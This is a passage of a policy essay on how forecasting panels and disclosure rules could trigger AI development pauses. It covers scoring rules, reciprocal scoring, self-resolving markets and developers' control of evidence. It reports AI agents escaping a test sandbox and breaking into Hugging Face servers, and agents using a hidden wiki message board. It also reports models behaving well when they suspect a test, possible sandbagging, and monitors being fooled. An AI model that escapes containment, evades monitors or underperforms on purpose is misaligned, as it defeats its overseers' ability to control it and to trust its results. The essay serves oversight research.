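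For small, frequent decisions, Boeken and colleagues propose a score that removes the advantage of steering the regulator towards predictable outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 similar releases a 30% chance of a minor incident, all 20 go ahead, and three have incidents. The squared difference between her forecast and the observed rate of 15% is 0.0225. Some of that difference may be luck, so the regulator subtracts an estimate of luck's contribution, 0.15 × 0.85 / 19 = 0.0067, and gives her a penalty of 0.0158. This method needs at least two outcomes under the same action, so it can't score a warning about a single unprecedented disaster. It also doesn't penalise lies about actions that the regulator never takes.

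### Nearer questions

Abaluck's test questions, such as release dates and benchmark scores, would give forecasters a track record even if the question about disaster never resolved. But a pause would also affect many of these questions. If development stops, the company releases no model, and a forecaster who said "not this year" scores well whether or not she understood the company's plans. She may even have caused the pause by forecasting a high risk.

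Questions about models that already exist are safer, because evaluators can test those models during a pause. Abaluck suggests several suitable questions, including how well a model solves problems in biological laboratory work and how much it can speed up the training of an older model. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview made a small network train about 52 times faster, while a skilled human achieved a fourfold speedup. Another question is how many people a model could persuade, on a fixed budget, to buy a product or exercise that day.

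In the 2022 existential risk tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. A test with many such questions can reward the wrong habit of always predicting no change. It is also unclear whether skill at these questions carries over to forecasting disasters.

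An interested forecaster could do well on a test of unlikely events by understating the risk. Suppose a regulator asks 20 questions about unrelated minor incidents, each with a true probability of 5%. There is a 36% chance that none of them occurs. If so, someone who says 0% every time gets a perfect score and beats every honest forecaster. Honest forecasts still score better on average, but only by 0.0025 of a Brier point per question. A better test would include more events with probabilities closer to 50%, and enough of them to reveal a forecaster who always plays down the risk.

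A developer could also time a release to match its employees' forecasts, so people with no connection to the developer should choose the test questions and check the results.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn money for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into independent groups and rewarding each person for getting close to the other group's median. The regulator can therefore score everyone immediately, even if a pause goes ahead. Karger and colleagues hope that someone who expects the other group to be careful and honest will predict its answer by working out the truth.

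The method worked well in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people in June 2021. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some could win $100 for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only by lottery.

| Reward | Participants | Median error on best guesses | Median error including ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
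| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

(The errors are on a standardised scale, with more negative numbers meaning greater accuracy.)

Reciprocal scoring did as well as rewarding accuracy directly when the researchers scored only people's best guesses, and slightly worse when they also scored the ranges people gave around those guesses. Both methods did better than giving people no incentive to be accurate.

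This is good evidence that predicting others can motivate people to look for the truth. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so participants were predicting the answers of people who had a direct reason to be right. In a pause, neither group would have that reason. The experiment also gave no one a reason to prefer a particular answer.

A second study used questions closer to those a regulator would ask. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies. The teams agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecasts of total deaths were too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast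 about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

Seven of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey afterwards also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated that the difference averaged 15%.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "not knave-proof", because everyone could earn a prize by agreeing on a lazy answer such as zero. They show that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, and expects careful research to lead to the same answer. People who disagree deeply about AI may not expect careful research to lead to the same answer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed specialists' or superforecasters' views, although both groups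 had incentives to share their best arguments. If specialists formed one team and superforecasters the other, each team could earn more by stating the other's view than its own. Putting members of both groups on each team would reduce this problem.

Private information creates a worse problem for AI. A forecaster who knows something important scores best by ignoring it unless she expects the other group to know it too. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But 50 outsiders are no more likely than five to discover the results of a secret test. Suppose an employee has seen those results and believes the risk is 30%, but expects the other team to say 10.5%. Reporting 30% would cost her about $380 at $10,000 per Brier point.

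Reciprocal scoring can also spread a dishonest forecast from one team to another. If a ten-person panel splits into two teams of five, three captured members can set their team's median at 1%. If the other team hears about this, all five of its members score best by forecasting 1% too. Keeping the teams' membership secret makes such a plan harder, and comparing each forecast with the medians of several other teams would reduce any one team's influence.

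### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market is meant to handle private information by letting forecasters learn from one another. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose asking people one at a time, with each person seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast stands in for the truth. The last forecaster and a fixed number of people just before them receive a flat fee, and everyone earlier earns money for moving the market towards the last forecast.

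If someone moves the forecast from *a* to *b* and the final forecast is *r*, her payment is proportional to

*r* × ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

For example, suppose she raises the forecast from 10% to 20%, and her payment is $10,000 times the formula's result. She earns about $850 if the final forecast is 25% and loses about $529 if it is 8%.

The gap between the people who earn such payments and the final forecaster matters because it discourages lying. If the next person's answer decided your payment, you might mislead her and profit from her mistake. If enough well-informed people come between you and the final forecaster, their information should outweigh your lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then each person's best strategy, provided everyone else is honest.

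This result holds only if everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons correctly from the evidence, and cares only about their average payment. Each person must also have some useful evidence that is independent of everyone else's once the true answer is known. Two employees who have seen the same test results don't meet that last condition, and neither do five AI evaluators built on the same model.

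The market can also settle into useless patterns. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody gains under the payment formula and the market yields no new information. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on real forecasters, and called this the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical that self-resolving markets will work. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so this isn't evidence that the method works.

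A market whose final forecast triggers a pause would also be easy to exploit. The final forecaster gets a flat fee whatever she says, and her answer could decide whether the pause happens. Suppose the market has a 2.5% chance of ending after each forecast, so about 40 people take part on average and each has a 2.5% chance of giving the final answer. If an employee would lose $10 million in a pause, that chance alone is worth up to $250,000 to her. Basing the trigger on the average of many forecasts would reduce her influence.

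The regulator could instead have people it trusts forecast last in the market, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest. This would give earlier forecasters a good reason to be honest, as long as they trusted those people too. But whoever chose the final group would greatly influence what everyone else found profitable to say.

Researchers have also used forms of peer prediction to judge AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to answers of 300 to 1,000 words and scores the models' reasoning as well as their conclusions. The researchers could check the method because they knew the answers to their test questions, which they hid from the scoring system. Forecasts of what would have happened without a pause can't be checked this way, because nobody will know the correct answers.

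Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes scoring each of an AI's forecasts partly against the next one, and the last against the actual outcome. It explains that without this final check, the AI could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. A pause that prevents the outcome also removes the check.

### Asking experts what would have happened

A regulator could score forecasts against a later review. Once the pause has begun, auditors would examine the model that caused the alarm, and reviewers would estimate the risk if development had continued. Each forecaster's penalty would be the squared difference between their forecast and that estimate. If the reviewers settled on 20%, a forecast of 30% would be penalized 0.01, a forecast of 2% would be penalized 0.0324, and a forecast of 60% would be penalized 0.16. Unlike cancelling the question, this penalizes forecasts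 that are too high as well as those that are too low.

The reviewers don't need to know the truth, as long as they are honest and learn more than the forecasters did. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% because she thinks the audit is equally likely to lead reviewers to say 50% or 10%. The average of those answers is 30%, so she does best by saying 30%. Self-resolving markets work on the same idea, but the reviewers could also use evidence that nobody had when the alarm was raised.

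Karger and colleagues compared their teams' forecasts about Covid policies with later studies of what those policies had achieved, and the results were somewhat encouraging. One study of 114 areas in Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, which agreed with the forecasts. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the best single policy. The teams had imagined a stricter order than most American states imposed, so it is hard to say whether they were right.

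Those studies could compare places that had adopted different policies, but reviewers of a worldwide AI pause could not. They could test whether the paused model gave dangerous advice, but they would have to guess whether anyone would have acted on it and whether other safeguards would have stopped them. A year without an incident might also make the original danger seem less serious than it was.

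The reviewers would need protection from interested parties for the same reasons as the forecasters. A company would want them to call the pause a false alarm, particularly if it hoped to claim compensation. The regulator and the advocates who called for the pause would want them to say it was necessary. Anyone who made one of the original forecasts has a reason to defend it. None of them should sit on the review, although all of them could give evidence.

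If forecasters expect a biased review, that expectation can distort their answers before the review begins. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% but expects the company's allies to dominate the review and settle on 3%. At $10,000 per Brier point, honestly reporting 30% would cost her $729. The regulator should fix the selection method before asking for forecasts, but pick the reviewers by lot after the pause begins, so that nobody can influence them in advance. Reviewers should give their own probabilities before they see the forecasts they are judging.

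Keeping the review separate from the decision to end the pause would also help. If the same finding settled the forecasters' payments and allowed the company to resume work, the company would have billions of dollars at stake in that finding. Nobody can check the reviewers' final answer, but the regulator could check some of their reasoning by asking them to predict the result of each test before auditors run it on the paused model. A reviewer who repeatedly and wrongly predicts that the model will refuse dangerous requests should have to explain why the rest of her judgement deserves more trust.

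## How developers control the information that forecasts depend on

The companies that build the newest AI models hold most of the evidence about them, so even an honest panel depends on what those companies share. Suppose a developer shows the invented panel's six independents four reassuring test results but withholds a worrying fifth, and each independent lowers their forecast by one percentage point. Their mean falls from 10.5% to 9.5%, and there is no pause. A median or trimmed mean would fall by the same amount, and choosing panelists by lottery would only replace these six with other people who had seen the same four results.

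A developer can control the information forecasters see more easily than it can capture forecasters one at a time. Even if a company keeps a result secret only to stop rivals from copying its methods, the panel's forecast will be just as wrong as if the company had meant to mislead it.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and some are never released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models, so a forecaster who relied on its results would be judging the industry by what it had already released.

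Kinniment and her colleagues work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Between August and October 2026, METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

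Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's staff, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If such a well-informed forecaster can be that far off, a panel without inside information could easily be too.

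Anthropic's August 2026 risk report refers to one of the company's unreleased models as Model 2. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may have held it back because it was specialised for internal work, or because it was too capable or dangerous to release, a distinction that would matter to a forecaster.

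### The timing and wording of disclosures

A developer can also disclose relevant information late. In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another solve tasks. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months. Any forecast of AI incidents made that summer was therefore missing a relevant incident.

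Anthropic's August report shows how much wording can matter. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version the company also said that the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

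The public statement left out the uncertainty that a forecaster most needed, though it was not false. The report described the situation on July 15. On November 5, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A panel that met in September would have had only the public version.

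If a panel forecasts on the first of every month, a developer can keep its worst test result out of the forecast for almost a month by finishing that test on the second. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to report results within a few days and letting the panel revise its forecast at any time.

### Which tests to run, and how hard to try

Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified these tests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and object that private testing lets a company publish only its best score. Chatbot Arena measures popularity, but a company could also run safety tests privately and publish only the best result.

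Suppose a panel thinks there is a 12% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model passes any one safety test 30% of the time, and a safe one passes 90% of the time. If the company names one test in advance and the model passes it, the panel should lower its estimate to 4.3%. If the company instead runs five independent tests and publishes one pass, the panel has learned only that the model passed at least once. A dangerous model would pass at least one of the five tests 83% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to 10.2%. A panel that didn't know about the other four tests would still estimate 4.3%, and a commitment triggered at 10% would not take effect when it should.

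Companies can also publish conclusions without the results behind them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders saw only in summary. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

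A test result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it can include giving the model better tools, more attempts or extra training on similar tasks. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on one set of programming problems ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software built around it. A company that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous skills could use the worse software.

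There doesn't seem to be a public case of a frontier developer doing this deliberately, and a deliberate case would be hard to tell apart from laziness or a tight deadline. A company might also train a model to underperform. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the relevant tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. A panel should at least ask how much time and computing power went into each test, and whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped.

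### Who pays for the benchmark

Several forecasters in Todd's comparison tried to predict scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld some of them as a check.

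The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April. It was different from the version tested earlier and used less computing power, so the gap between the two scores isn't evidence of cheating. But forecasters comparing them needed to know who had paid for the benchmark and who had seen the questions.

Inflated scores on a general benchmark would tend to raise forecasts of AI's abilities, which might trigger a pause early. A developer that sponsors a benchmark of dangerous skills would instead want low scores, and could pay for easier questions on the skills its models lack.

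### Confidentiality and the fear of losing access

Evaluators who see private information usually have to accept limits on what they publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether the removed material mattered to its findings. The report begins by explaining that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster.

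That is a serious reason, since faster rivals could also increase the risk. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The best arrangement for a forecasting panel is probably for its members to see the evidence under seal, as METR did. The public would then have to trust the panel, but the forecasts would be better informed.

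A developer could also stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. There is no clear public case of a frontier developer doing this, but Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site. Facebook said the researchers had broken its privacy rules, while the researchers said the company wanted to silence them. By contrast, Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised the company's February report.

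Fear of losing access can still affect what evaluators write. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank in acknowledging that METR depends on good relations with companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its assessment. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may not have changed its conclusions, which it stands by, but a panel deciding whether one company should pause might want those comparisons.

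### Choosing alarming evidence

Pause advocates can select evidence too, although they have less private information to hide. In the example above, suppose an advocacy group runs the five tests and publishes only a failure. A safe model fails any one test 10% of the time, so it fails at least one of the five 41% of the time. The panel should raise its estimate from 12% to 25%, but it would raise the estimate to 49% if it believed the group had run only one test.

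Advocates can also publicise the most frightening part of a careful report. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* urges Congress to require outside evaluation and presents the Frontier Risk Report as showing that the most capable AI systems "are not behaving as intended". The report supports this, since METR found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

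But it found that the agents couldn't have made such a deployment hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The report gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, which are among the easiest results to turn into headlines.

A panel's administrator could require both sides to register their tests before running them and to submit every result. A company or campaign could still submit an unregistered test, but would have to say how many others it had run.

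### When models suspect a test

Even if a developer shares everything, its test results may be less informative than they seem, because AI models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a recent frontier model usually considered that it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test and differently when it doesn't, its test results will be reassuring but poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

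Suppose a dangerous model would fail 70% of tests if it never suspected it was being tested, but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects 90% of tests, it will fail only 7% of all tests. A clean result is then much weaker evidence of safety, and repeating the same test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or study how it behaves in real work, where it has less reason to expect one. They need the developer's permission for both. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models, which ordinary users may never see.

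### Legal duties to disclose

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These internal-use summaries matter for forecasts because they cover some models the public has never seen.

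The company does the assessment, pays for it and writes the summary. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The summaries about internal models are exempt from the state's public records law, so an independent panel would need separate permission to read them.

Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law defines these incidents narrowly, mostly as deaths, injuries and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, so OpenAI might not have had to report an episode like the one on the wiki. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the company in the earlier example would lose $300 billion in a pause, or 300,000 times as much.

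The European code of practice has stricter testing rules. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report before they put a covered model on the market, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities and guard against models that deliberately underperform on tests. The developer again bears the cost, and the public gets at most a summary. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

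Neither set of rules was written to provide information to a forecasting panel. The simplest improvement would be to give the panel the same confidential documents the officials receive, on the same day.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

The Frontier Risk Report tried out an arrangement closer to what a panel would need. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which the companies had no right to approve.

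A company could still redact or anonymise its private information, and METR reported a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad result, readers wouldn't have known.

METR relies mainly on donations. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or gifts made or directed by frontier company employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing access from developers.

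In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed making this kind of access permanent and said his own company would start at once. Embedded evaluators would study how a company trains its models, test the finished models, check whether the company follows its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company also gave them equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, are also working with the company. Anthropic's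 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The value of access became clear even before this. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents, and had disabled or fooled it with modest effort. An outside forecaster might have assumed that the monitoring was sound. (METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find the same thing very hard.)

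Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison with banks fails because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's staff work from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close might have to step aside from an audit.

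The staffing complaint is partly justified. The autumn study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Still, a forecaster who read the study learned far more than the company's public report had revealed.

A law could address the objection that developers can revoke evaluators' access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American legislation. If the law required them, a company could no longer end the arrangement because of a critical report, but lawmakers would still have to decide who pays the evaluators and who chooses them.

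The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

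The accord's main weakness for forecasting is that the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. A board that knew the controls had failed could withhold that information from a forecasting panel without breaking any of the accord's four requirements.

### Verifying what the computers are doing

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the figures, ideally with government support. A forecasting panel could then see a sudden shift of computing power into AI research, an early sign that progress might speed up, before any new model was ready to test.

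The auditors would have to check that the computers they can see are doing what the company says, and that there are no others. Suppose a company declares 100 units of computing power and uses 30 of them for AI research. If it also uses 25 units for research in a data centre that the auditors don't know about, the real share of its computing power spent on research is 44% instead of 30%. The company could also hide research among its customer services, or have another company's models do some of it.

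AI Futures Project has suggested that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough to verify such figures if the penalties for lying were harsh, although it would prefer to have auditors as well. Lifland's scheme was still a proposal in November 2026. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show how much research a company was doing but not what the research had found. If research on ten percent of a company's computers produced a breakthrough, the accounts would look the same as if it had produced nothing.

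### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a result that their company has kept secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it and said it had never taken anyone's shares. A former employee who wanted to warn a forecasting panel could have faced losing much of their savings.

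SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across an alarming result might not qualify. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A forecasting panel isn't among the protected recipients, so a government that set one up would need to add it.

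These legal protections are more durable than a voluntary evaluation because a company can't cancel them when a report embarrasses it. However, the employee still risks her career and can only report what she knows. If the company limits each secret to a few people, it is also easier to guess who reported it.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who can end it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 reports | Developer | Lawmakers | Redacted material; internal-use summaries, from the public |
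| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer can leave the code, but not the AI Act | Full reports, from the public |
| Frontier Risk Report | METR's donors; developers gave access and free computing | Each company, silently, before it approved disclosures | Redacted material; some unflattering claims |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Anthropic | Redacted material |
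| White House Accord | Presumably the companies | Each company | Auditors' reports, unless the company publishes them |
| Verified computing reports | Unsettled | Unsettled | Undeclared computers; research findings |
| Whistleblower protection | Employee bears most of the risk | Lawmakers | Anything the employee doesn't know |

### Treating silence as a warning

Fines for concealment, such as those Abaluck proposes, work only if someone discovers what a company has hidden. A panel could instead treat missing information as a sign of danger, which would give the company a reason to produce it.

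Suppose a company has a test result that would lead an honest panel to put the risk at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% or 18%, and that the panel initially thinks these equally likely. If the company stays silent, the panel forecasts the average, 10%. A company at 2% or 6% would rather publish. The panel therefore assumes that a silent company is at 10% or above, and raises its forecast to 14%. Now a company at 10% would rather publish too, and once the panel takes that into account, so would a company at 14%. In the end, only a company at 18% has nothing to gain by publishing.

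Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if the company can prove its result and the panel draws the right conclusion from silence. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players often withheld unfavourable information, and the players judging them underestimated how bad it was. A written rule on how to interpret silence would help, because the panel wouldn't have to rely on each member being suspicious enough.

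The rule does harm when companies have innocent reasons for silence. Suppose half of all companies can't publish their result, whatever it is, because it would reveal a trade secret. The others publish results up to 10% and hide results of 14% and 18%. The average risk at a silent company is then 11.7%, so silence still triggers a pause at a 10% threshold. But two in every seven silent companies have a risk of only 2% or 6%. Pausing them unnecessarily is expensive if each pause costs $10 billion, and it punishes companies for protecting secrets that regulators may also want protected.

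Sealed disclosure can prevent many false alarms. If companies can show results to the panel without publishing them, perhaps only one in ten still has a good reason to refuse. In this example, the share of all companies that suffer a false alarm falls from 20% to 4%. A regulator could further reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to silence with an inspection first, and ordering a pause only if the company turned the inspectors away.

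The administrator should also fix the list of required information in advance. Otherwise a rival or a pause advocate could keep asking for new documents until the company failed to produce one. The panel should count a company's refusal to share information only once. If the forecasters have already raised their estimates because a company refused to share a result, a rule that added three percentage points for the missing result could trigger a pause even though the forecasters' actual estimate was 8%.

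## Acting on forecasts or waiting for evidence

A regulator could do without interested forecasters by waiting until it had observed something. Regulators took this route with Libor when they replaced the banks' answers with records of real loans. An AI regulator could likewise order a pause only after a model had passed a particular test or caused an incident. Such a result would be harder to dispute or bend than a forecast, but it might come too late. (Most forecasters have been late about AI as well.)

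### How much warning a commitment needs

A commitment needs as much lead time as it takes to detect that the condition holds, decide what to do, and do it. If this takes six months and the trigger fires two months before the danger, the safeguards will be four months late.

METR's measurements make a rough calculation possible. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, models will reach a horizon of *T* hours in

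3.6 × log₂(*T*/27) months.

Suppose a regulator thinks that models become dangerous at some horizon and needs six months to respond.

| Dangerous horizon | Time until models reach it | Horizon at which a six-month response must start |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2 months | 13 hours |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 9.5 months | 53 hours |

Because a response takes six months, the regulator should have started four months ago if the danger begins at 40 hours. If it begins at 167 hours, an evidence trigger can still work, but it has to fire at 53 hours, less than a third of the dangerous level.

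The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, models would reach 167 hours in less than five months. The trigger would then have to be set at 17 hours, which models have already passed.

Today's time horizon is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress. If the true horizon today is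 62 hours, the 167-hour level is only five months away, which is too soon for a six-month response.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. The relationship looks steadier above 30 minutes, which is mildly reassuring, though a month-long task is still well beyond what the models have completed.

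The choice of measure matters more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI's use in their own work. The time horizon, meaning the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, is 33 times as long in the test-based estimates as in OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as in Google's. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress. The actual time gap may be longer, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's tests would imply.

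So the same threshold could be met next year or in 2028, depending on whose tasks the regulator uses. The right choice of tasks depends on the danger. Finding a software flaw is quite like a benchmark task, with a clear goal and an obvious way to check success, but running a research programme is not. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would presumably argue for the internal measure, which also has the advantage that the developer collects the data.

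### When the evidence is the harm

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity, which staff traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

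OpenAI missed some of the signs, and when the June alert reached its staff, they made the wrong decision. A rule fixed in advance might have helped. If OpenAI had promised to stop any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, the May sighting would have required it to stop, without any forecast. Near misses like this make good evidence triggers because they come before serious harm and take little judgment to identify.

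OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra, in response to the harm itself. A 12% forecast probably wouldn't have had the same effect.

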